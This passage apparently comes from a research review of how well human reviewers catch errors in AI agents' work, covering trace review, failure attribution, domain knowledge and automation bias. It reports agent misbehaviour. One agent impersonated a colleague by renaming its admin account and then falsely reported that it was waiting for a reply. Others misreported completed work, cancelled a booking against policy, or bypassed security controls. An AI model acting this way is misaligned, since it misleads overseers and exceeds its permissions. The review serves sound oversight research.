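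The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages. Six participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Dependence between steps should produce this mistake, because a run with one bad assumption can look sensible at every other step. Dependence also helped some reviewers. One said that when they found an early error, they knew at once not to rely on anything that followed. The same reviewer complained that the cited text made this harder because it could put the steps in reverse order.

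#### A better display

For the last study, the team combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong.

The researchers report differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations:

*g* = *J* × (*M*new − *M*old) / *SD*

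*M*new and *M*old are the averages with the new and old displays, *SD* is the typical spread of individual results, and *J* is a correction that slightly reduces *g* in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. For example, when people missed an error, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the old display and 4.82 with the new one. Dividing the 1.18-point difference by an *SD* of about 1.34 and multiplying by a *J* of 0.96 gives a *g* of about 0.85.

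| Measure | Standard display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Seconds taken when people found an error | 271 | 230 | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

All three intervals are wide, and the one for speed includes zero. Across all verdicts, right and wrong, people saved only about 12 seconds. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and it is probably too narrow because the calculation treats several verdicts from the same person as independent.

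The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, a false acceptance rate of 46%, and that they rejected two right answers with the standard display and none with the new one. The whole gain in accuracy therefore came from right answers. The new display helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more. People were also more confident in their verdicts when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23).

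Part of the explanation may be that the display repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the checklist by hand from the agent's trace, so if the agent wrongly treated a requirement as met, the reviewer saw a green check mark. Participants also tended to check the parts they could be certain about. Nine of the 12 checked calculations, which can't reveal that a price was guessed, and they sometimes missed an error elsewhere in the run.

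Zhang, Hwang and Nam found much the same pattern with 14 people and a different display, which reopened the web pages the agent had relied on. People who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds, compared with 168 with an ordinary chat display with links, and average confidence over all answers rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, people ended with the correct answer in 19 of 28 cases (68%), compared with 17 of 28 (61%) with the chat display, a difference that could easily be chance. The task was harder than in the Microsoft-led study, because people had to supply the correct answer as well as notice the error.

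### Where the error enters

When an error carries through later steps, reviewers should look for where it started. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some software. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Those reports would have made sense if Alex had received the message, so a reviewer who read only the second half of the trace would think a colleague was slow to reply.

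Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, most of them answering research questions. In the 88 runs from their main dataset, the error typically entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and used it again.

A person reading the whole trace would often have had a chance to notice the error. In 68 runs (72%), the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. They never mentioned it in 41, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that its distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms it had found as verified.

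These figures depend on an AI model, Claude, which read each trace and filled in the records. Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far people would agree with Claude's records, but they did compare them with labels from human experts, who had marked the step that decided each failure. The step where Claude placed the origin of the error was within one step of the experts' choice in 66% of short runs and 45% of long ones. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude placed the origin earlier than the experts did, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the mistake that the agent acted on at the step the experts marked.

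*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which used human labels of 486 failed customer service and programming runs, found that the critical errors often came later, in the middle or towards the end. The agents first gathered information, by questioning a customer or exploring code, and made the important decisions afterwards. A rule such as "check the first fifth of the trace" would therefore work for some tasks but not others.

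Mistakes don't always carry forward, either. In a separate sample of 50 failed runs, Qi and colleagues counted 381 mistakes, or nearly eight per run. Excluding the one critical error in each run, agents later repaired 62% of the mistakes, and another 7% had no effect on anything that followed. Agents therefore succeed more often than the 20-step arithmetic suggests, and a reviewer who rejects every result with a mistake in its trace would reject some sound work. How often reviewers do that is unknown, since all of these runs had failed.

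### Finding the step that decided the outcome

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the usual definition of a decisive error. An error is decisive if the run would have succeeded had that step been corrected, with everything before it unchanged and the rest of the run continuing properly. When several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

Three specialists spent a combined 84 hours using the definition to label 184 failed runs, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They sometimes had to revisit websites to find out whether the information had been missing or the agent had overlooked it. They settled on a single answer only after discussion.

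#### How much annotators agree

Raw agreement between annotators can look better than it is. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people recorded which types of error occurred in each run. Their entries matched 86.8% of the time. But if most types of error are absent from most runs, two people who usually answer "absent" will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

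Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In *AlphaDiana* it was 0.47, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 75% of the time. Fleiss' kappa is the equivalent for three or more people, and Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure.

People agree fairly well on whether an agent finished its task. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a test of computer-use agents, reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.88 on that question. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a second person judged 120 customer-service runs. Their kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly, but only 0.31 on whether it had followed company policy, even after they had met to agree on the criteria.

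Agreement on where the error occurred varies much more. Qi and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 for customer-service runs, which averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming runs, which averaged 120. They dropped the few runs where no two of the three annotators chose the same step. *How2Everything* (2026) found an alpha of 0.31 for agreement on where the first serious failure occurred in a written set of instructions.

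| What people had to agree on | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent completed the task | *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | κ = 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Whether the agent handled the request correctly | Im | κ = 0.69 |
| Whether the agent followed the policy | Im | κ = 0.31 |
| Which types of error occurred | *AlphaDiana* | κ = 0.47 |
| Which step was critical, customer service | Qi and colleagues | κ = 0.91 |
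| Which step was critical, programming | Qi and colleagues | κ = 0.67 |
| Where written instructions first fail | *How2Everything* | α = 0.31 |

*Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for several labels on 1,184 failed programming runs. But both annotators started from the same AI-written draft, which probably raised their agreement.

#### Why experts pick different steps

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that many failures have no single decisive step. They asked three experts to mark every step that helped cause the failure in 289 runs, with no guidance on what a good run should look like. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one.

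They explain that agents can reach the same goal by different routes, so which step an analyst blames depends on the route the analyst expected. An analyst who expects the agent to search the web first will object to an early attempt to write code, while another will accept the code and blame a later step. In Qi and colleagues' study, annotators had to name only the earliest mistake responsible for the failure and support it with evidence from the run. That narrower question probably explains much of the higher agreement.

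Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people have found the right step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), one person with a software engineering background read 40 runs, 10 of which were decoys. The researchers compared this person's labels with the agent's chance of success at each point in the run. The annotator mostly avoided marking errors in successful runs, but most of the labels fell on steps where the agent's chances had already dropped or didn't change. The same was true of labels from AI models. Although only one person took part, the result suggests that readers tend to notice where a failure becomes visible instead of where it began.

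Expert labels can also miss causes outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched the original logs from Zhang, Yin and colleagues' dataset and found that 26 of the 58 runs by one hand-built system had crashed when a content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts had to name an agent, and in 21 of those 25 runs they blamed an agent other than the coordinating one, whose request the filter had blocked.

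The verdict on the result is therefore a safer ground truth for testing human evaluators than the location of the error. In some tasks, nobody has to read the steps to reach that verdict. Im describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation against policy and then ended the conversation politely. An AI judge that read the transcripts approved all 11 runs with such a forbidden change. A simple rule that checked only whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred caught all 11. The rule can't detect when a permitted change was the wrong one, and somebody has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

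### What users report

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examined failures outside the laboratory. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used an AI model to pick out 4,367 in which users described an agent not behaving as they had expected. Of the 23 categories of failure, the most common was an agent that kept running without making progress (15% of the reported failures), followed by ignoring an instruction (13%) and departing from the agreed plan (12%). In another 10%, the agent misreported what it had done. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported changing it.

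Only 0.5% of the reports describe an agent that kept following a plan after events had made it useless, which is the category closest to an error that carries forward. Such failures may be rare, but they may also be underreported, because users can report only what they notice, and an agent that sticks to a bad assumption may look as if it is working normally.

The researchers also showed 73 experienced users short scenarios based on the posts. Each person rated five categories of failure for how serious they were and how easy they would be to notice. Across all 23 categories, failures rated more serious also tended to be rated harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). Examples of serious, hard-to-notice failures include an agent bypassing a security control or taking a major action without asking. These ratings are opinions about hypothetical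 cases, so they don't show how often people miss such failures. People may also find it hard to rate the two qualities separately, because a failure can seem worse if nobody would notice it.

People who had experienced a type of failure thought it was easier to notice than people who found it plausible but had never experienced it. They may have learned what to look for. It's also possible that some people who believe they have never experienced a failure had one without noticing.

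### Separating dependence from length

None of these studies varies how much the steps depend on each other while keeping the number of steps the same. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed less on longer runs, but the longer runs were programming tasks and the shorter ones were customer service. In the Microsoft-led study of live tasks, teams did worst on the aquarium question, where one guess affected the final figure, and better on the recipe list, where missing one recipe doesn't affect the others. That order is consistent with an effect of dependence between steps, but the aquarium task also involved a price the agent couldn't find, prices that changed daily and an unstated assumption about residence, any of which could explain the result.

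The evidence shows that the proposed mechanism occurs. People approved wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and they checked calculations while missing errors elsewhere. But the evidence doesn't show how many false acceptances dependence between steps adds beyond those caused by long traces and missing information.

Researchers could test whether the way an error spreads affects how often reviewers accept the result. They could show reviewers two versions of a 20-step run in which an agent collects prices in several cities and reports a total. In one version, the agent misreads a single price. In the other, it chooses the wrong travel date early on, then copies every price correctly for that date. If both totals are wrong by the same amount, any difference in acceptance would come from how the error spread. Showing half of the reviewers the original request beside every step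 would test whether comparing with the request removes that difference.

Studies that only compare long runs with short ones have a further problem, because agents choose their own steps. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A long trace may therefore mean that something has already gone wrong. An organisation that labels tasks in advance can't know how long the trace will be, but it can often tell which facts the rest of the work will depend on, such as the ticket prices in the aquarium task, and have someone check those first.

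## Unfamiliar rules: judging work without knowing how the domain behaves

Checking the facts behind an AI's answer helps only if the reviewer knows what follows from them. Suppose an AI writes a program that refunds part of an insurance premium when a customer cancels early. The insurer's convention is to count the actual number of days in the year, but the program always divides by 365, so its refunds in leap years are slightly wrong. A reviewer might approve the program for any of these reasons:

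- Missing facts: the reviewer sees a list of refunds but not the dates, premiums or code behind them.
- Missing rules: the reviewer sees everything, including the number 365, but doesn't know how insurers count days.
- Missing feedback: the reviewer has approved such programs for years, but nobody ever reported which refunds were wrong, so there was no chance to learn the rule.

A reviewer faces unknown dynamics when they don't know the domain's rules, and partial observability when they lack facts about a particular case. A rule applies to all similar cases, so a reviewer who learns it once can use it again. Feedback, though not one of the five properties, affects whether a reviewer who starts without the rules ever learns them.

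### When experience produces skill

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experts. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) suggested that the two sides had studied different kinds of work. Researchers who found experts' decisions flawed had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those who found experts highly competent had mostly studied fields such as physics, where the subject matter doesn't change. In Shanteau's theory, competence depends not only on the expert's knowledge, traits, skills and strategies but also on whether the task has suitable characteristics, which earlier research had paid too little attention to.

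In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. They had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders.

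Nurses in newborn intensive care could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, because the infections have early signs and experienced nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock traders also have long experience, but they have little to learn from, because any public information that predicted a share's value would already be reflected in its price. A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but they can learn which bets are favourable.

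The same person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Shanteau listed professions with real expertise and professions without it, and nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such mixtures are typical, so a job title is a poor guide to whether someone knows the rules of a particular task.

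Where the cues are weak, people also apply them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's diagnoses, and on new cases the formula was almost always more accurate than that clinician. The formula used no information that the clinician lacked, but it treated similar cases in the same way.

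#### Feedback that misleads

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler connect the two conditions by pointing out that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable. But even plentiful feedback can teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". In his best-known example, an early twentieth-century physician often predicted that patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

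*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015), which Hogarth co-wrote, gives a more general definition. An environment is kind if the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they later use it, and wicked if it doesn't.

According to this research, people who check AI work should judge it reliably if right and wrong outputs differ in regular ways and the reviewers find out which were which. They may rarely find out. Suppose a reviewer approves 100 outputs, 20 of them are wrong, and only 2 of those 20 ever cause a complaint. The reviewer appears to have been right 98% of the time, but was right only 80% of the time. Nobody uses the outputs the reviewer rejected, so nobody discovers which of them were fine.

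The AI can also change faster than the reviewer learns, so lessons from one model may not hold for the next. Features that suggest care in human work, such as tidy code, may mean little in AI work.

It can be hard to tell in advance how regular an environment is. Kahneman and Klein judge long-term political events to be unpredictable largely because, in a long study, experts forecast them no better than newspaper readers did. Inferring unpredictability from experts' poor forecasts can explain poor judgement afterwards but can't predict it. Their conclusions are also about intuitive answers, which come to mind without deliberate thought, while a person checking AI work can often look up the rules.

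### Judging a model that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people could judge an AI's answers in fields they didn't know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. The AI gave its own answers, whereas in most debate experiments it defends an assigned one. It was right 75% of the time, so a person who always agreed with it would score 75%. The researchers told participants only that the AI was right most of the time.

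#### Reading arguments for both answers

The first experiment had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four questions, one from each field, and GPT-3.5's direct answer was wrong on exactly one of them. Participants first said how likely each answer was to be right, then chatted with the model and gave new probabilities. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question and could not consult other sources.

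Chatting with the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, still significantly below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with it. When the model's direct answer was wrong, people answered correctly in 72 of 192 cases (38%). The overall accuracy implies that they answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model was right. If agreeing with the model counts as accepting its answer, *d′* is roughly 0.6 and *c* is roughly −0.6. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had about the same *d′* but leaned less strongly towards accepting.

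Even the 38% overstates how often people caught an error. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the chat, so the person only had to believe it. In another 12, the person seems to have entered the wrong choice by accident, already knew the answer, used an outside source or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. People can look for contradictions without knowing the rules of law or surgery, but this won't work on a model that is consistently wrong.

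Reading both arguments made people more cautious. On average, the chat multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 2.9 if they had read both arguments and by about 5.0 if they hadn't. Those who had read both were also right more often when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001), although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

The arguments did not significantly improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. When a model is right three times in four, more cautious reviewers must gain three percentage points of accuracy on its wrong answers to offset each point they lose on its right ones. People who had read both arguments also gave less accurate probabilities, because they trusted the model less even though it was usually right. An organisation that worries mainly about reviewers accepting wrong answers might still want them to read both arguments.

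#### Researching the answer online

The main experiment gave people more time and let them look up the rules. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions from the same fields. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check its answer.

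The list didn't improve final accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The other 39 could earn $15 for each correct answer, and the list made no measurable difference for them.

After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong and even when they had money at stake. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them distinguish the two.

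Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. One Lojban question shows how this could happen. It asked which of two sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the options differed only in whether they used *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 suggested six things to research, and two of them concerned phrases that appear in both options. Confirming those phrases would make the AI look reliable but couldn't show which option was right. People who don't know a field also have trouble telling which facts would settle a question. Specialists judged only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions likely to help.

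Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. So at least some people could find the rules and apply them. The scores of those who saw GPT-4's answers were close to 75%, as one would expect if most of them usually adopted its answer. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the group without AI answers, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

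#### How much of the error comes from missing rules

The experiments show that people without specialist knowledge miss most of a fairly accurate model's errors. They don't show how many errors people would have caught if they had known the rules, because no group of specialists judged the same answers. Some participants had medical or legal experience, which made no significant difference, but legal experience doesn't prepare someone to judge answers about surgery or Lojban. Participants were also told that the model was usually right, which probably encouraged them to agree with it. Teaching half of them some Lojban beforehand would separate the effect of not knowing the rules from the effect of being told that the model was usually right.

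GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old. A newer model would get more of these questions right, so reviewers who agreed with it would be right more often and would have fewer errors to learn from. The 2026 conference version of *Confirmation bias* cautions that the lack of benefit from its two forms of help is weak evidence about whether more elaborate methods would work.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

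An earlier study had more encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who chatted with an AI model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people working without it. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about factual questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Longer conversations ended in wrong answers more often, though the opposite might be expected if cross-examination was what helped. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The researchers propose that people may have answered the questions they knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

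A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can score higher than either would alone, even if the person can't spot any of the model's errors. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. The person knows the answers to 30 and, working alone, guesses the other 70, which gives about 48 right answers. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on those they don't. If the person answers the 30 and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, the total is 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79. But the person also accepts all 21 of the model's wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions, so the false acceptance rate on those questions is 100%.

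The advantage disappears as the model improves. Suppose a better model gets 90 right, including all 30 that the person knows. The person can't correct any of its ten errors, so the two together also score 90.

The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. On the study's reading comprehension questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy, so the strategy may not explain the gains there. But the example shows why a team's overall accuracy is poor evidence that its human member can judge unfamiliar work. Testing that ability requires separately scoring the questions the person couldn't have answered alone.

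### Bugs that break a convention

Missing facts and missing rules are easier to separate in code, because a reviewer can see the whole program and still not know the convention it breaks. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) tested this on AI reviewers, so its results are only indirect evidence about people.

Zietsman planted one bug in each of several short functions and had AI models review each function five times. Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a mishandled leap year, in every run. It was less reliable with bugs that broke a particular field's conventions. It always caught a fixed 365 in an insurance premium calculation, perhaps because that number looks suspicious in any program. But in all five runs it missed that another function estimated interest rates between two known points by a method the market doesn't use. Each time, it raised a concern about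 the order of the data instead and declared the function correct.

Another test used four AI reviewers and five new functions:

| Convention that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for jet and piston aircraft | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| When a "gas day" begins in energy trading | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
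| How to check a ship's identification number | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| How to calculate an electricity bill | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30 and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. The swap looks sensible to someone who assumes that larger aircraft need a larger reserve. In every run, Claude stated that the swapped figures were the official rule. A reviewer who doesn't know a rule may make a plausible guess about it and then feel sure that the code follows the rule.

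In the interest-rate test, the descriptions inside the functions at first accidentally stated the conventions, so the reviewer could just compare the code with the description. Zietsman had to remove those statements to find out whether the reviewer knew the conventions itself. For human reviewers, too, a written rule might replace some of the experience needed to learn it, although somebody has to know the rule exists to write it down.

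The experiments were small, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the theory. Repeated runs of one model on one function tend to agree, so the 100 reviews in the table contain much less information than 100 separate tests would. Every function had a bug, so the results can't show how often the reviewers would reject correct code.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Specialists can also lack rules, because some fields have few reliable ones. Researchers often have to judge an idea before anyone has tried it, and they seldom learn how the ideas they rejected would have turned out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared such judgements with later results.

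In an earlier study, experts rated ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by people and others by an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, randomly assigned each one an idea within their preferred topics, and paid them to carry it out. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and each wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or the AI had written the original idea.

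| Average score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, experts rated the 24 AI ideas significantly higher than the 19 human ones on all four measures. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored lower than the human ones, but not significantly. The drop was significantly larger for AI ideas on every measure. Individual ideas' scores before and after were mostly weakly related, so a high first rating did not reliably predict how an idea would turn out.

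The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Reviewers who rated the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the result was "pretty hard to predict" but that successful experiments would make a solid paper. Those who read the finished papers could see whether the method had worked, and they also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements. Some of these weaknesses were already in the proposals, but the reviewers there had almost entirely overlooked them.

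Some of the drop may come from how the researchers carried out the ideas. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned evaluation by human raters with automatic scoring, which made the work less impressive, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions. They also spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours on average, compared with 113 for the human ideas), though reviewers found the code equally good and equally faithful to the original idea. Any single project, like any single forecast, can also fail by bad luck.

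This is the clearest evidence here that people can overrate AI work more than human work of the same kind. The reviewers were experts in the field, so a lack of specialist knowledge alone doesn't explain it. The results of both the AI and human ideas were unknown when the experts first rated them, so missing results alone don't explain why the AI ideas' scores fell further. A likely reason is that the AI was better at making a proposal sound novel and exciting than at choosing a method that works. All the ideas concerned prompting, and the AI was a 2024 model, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other research and newer systems.

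### Tasks without clear criteria

Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that such errors will be especially dangerous in AI safety research. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as a correct answer, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't say how they know. The paper is about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

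The main example is deciding whether a powerful new AI is safe to use. Researchers can't release the system just to see whether it causes serious harm. They have to test something else instead, such as its honesty in staged situations, and judge how well the results predict its behaviour after release.

Other sciences also depend on difficult judgements, but later work often corrects the mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them to give it up. If people misjudge a dangerous AI, they might discover the mistake only after the AI causes harm. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the people who make this judgement can't get the feedback they need to become good at it.

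A collection of studies can also look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose ten studies all suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten are misleading about once in ten million times. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, they are all misleading one time in five. A reviewer could check each study correctly and still be far too confident by treating the studies as independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when AIs do the research, since copies of the same model tend to share assumptions.

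#### Errors unlike human ones

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which reviewers may miss because people wouldn't make them. In their example, an AI writes a test of whether another model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could read the name and behave well because of it.

The example involves both unknown dynamics and an unusual mistake. The reviewer can see the file name, but it looks harmless unless they know that the tested model can see it too. Once they know this, the mistake is easy to spot and fix.

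There is little direct evidence on whether unusual mistakes are harder to catch. In Zhou and colleagues' study, human supervisors missed some of the errors that models made on easy tasks, where people would expect almost none. But an odd mistake may attract attention, as GPT-4's clumsy lies seem to have done in Michael and colleagues' experiment. A fair test would plant typically human and typically AI errors of equal seriousness in the same work and compare how often reviewers caught each kind.

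#### Fuzziness as a predictor

The term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task" can't predict misjudgement, because its definition already includes flawed human judgement. Fuzziness alone could be a predictor, since researchers can measure in advance how often experts disagree. But people can judge some fuzzy tasks well, as the photograph of a bus shows. Recchia and colleagues' questions had definite answers, yet most participants, who lacked knowledge of the field, got them wrong when the AI did.

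Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of experiment. In the first, non-experts judge work that experts can check, and Recchia and colleagues ran a similar study. In the second, people and AI systems work on research problems whose results are already known, and Si and colleagues ran a study similar to this one. Neither study examined a judgement as open-ended as whether an AI is safe.

An organisation could find out more directly whether its reviewers know how a domain behaves by giving them a few short cases before they see any AI work and asking what should happen in each, such as how large a refund a customer should get in a leap year. It could also check its records for how often reviewers learned whether work they had approved was right.

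## Other predictors of error: expertise, time, trust and rare mistakes

Reviewers who know a domain's rules may still approve bad work because they are rushed, tired or used to the AI being right. Errors might therefore depend less on the five task properties than on who is checking and under what conditions. If so, different people would often reach different verdicts on the same output, and the same person's verdict would often change with how busy they were.

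### Automation bias and the effort of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendation instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it in aviation. It leads to omission errors, where someone misses a problem because the system raised no alert, and commission errors, where someone acts on a false alert. Both are a kind of false acceptance, since the person wrongly accepts either an alert or the lack of one.

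Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies from 1983 to 2015 and found automation bias even in people doing a single task. Specialists in human error had long thought it occurred only during multitasking, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links a related problem, complacency, to the same condition, in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The single tasks in the 2017 review typically involved diagnosing a problem instead of monitoring a system, and they had high verification complexity, meaning that the system's output was hard to check. The effort of checking could therefore be a separate predictor. The evidence is uneven, though, because few of the studies reported whether people made significantly more errors with the system than without it.

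A later experiment tested the idea on 120 medical students, who prescribed drugs for invented patients on a simulated computer system. Each patient's list included one drug that would be dangerous for them. In one condition the system's alerts were correct, in another they were switched off, and in a third the system missed the dangerous drug and raised a false alert about a safe one. Simple cases had three drugs and complex ones had eight. Students could check any drug in a built-in reference book.

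The wrong alerts caused both omission and commission errors, but *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that neither complexity nor interruptions affected how many errors occurred. In a second analysis, students who missed a dangerous drug had experienced less mental load than those who caught it. If overload caused the errors, one would expect the opposite, though the students who missed the drug may simply have tried less hard.

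How much the students checked was a better predictor. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) found that students who didn't open the relevant reference page generally made more errors. Students who opened the reference spent 34% of their time reading it when the alerts were off, 27% when they were wrong and 18% when they were correct. But 46% of the students who opened a page that contradicted a false alert still acted on the alert.

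The analysis also gives a rough idea of how much depends on the person. Differences between students accounted for 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent reading the reference. The other 77% was variation between one student's cases, which includes the effects of the alerts and the complexity as well as chance. So the same person checks quite differently from case to case, and knowing who the reviewer is would leave most of the variation unexplained. (The figure describes checking, not errors.)

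### Expertise, time and trust

Expertise seems to matter most when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
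|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the groups' accuracy differed by less than 3 percentage points. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy with a mostly correct AI would see little benefit from its most experienced staff, although they resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as beginners did. Wrong suggestions still lowered the most experienced group's accuracy by 37 points, more than the 26-point gap between them and the beginners. The groups were small, and the researchers, not a working AI, supplied the suggestions.

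Doctors reviewing messages in their own field can also miss most errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. They caught missing information about as often as false statements. The doctors presumably had the training to recognise these errors, so unfamiliar rules probably don't explain most of the misses.

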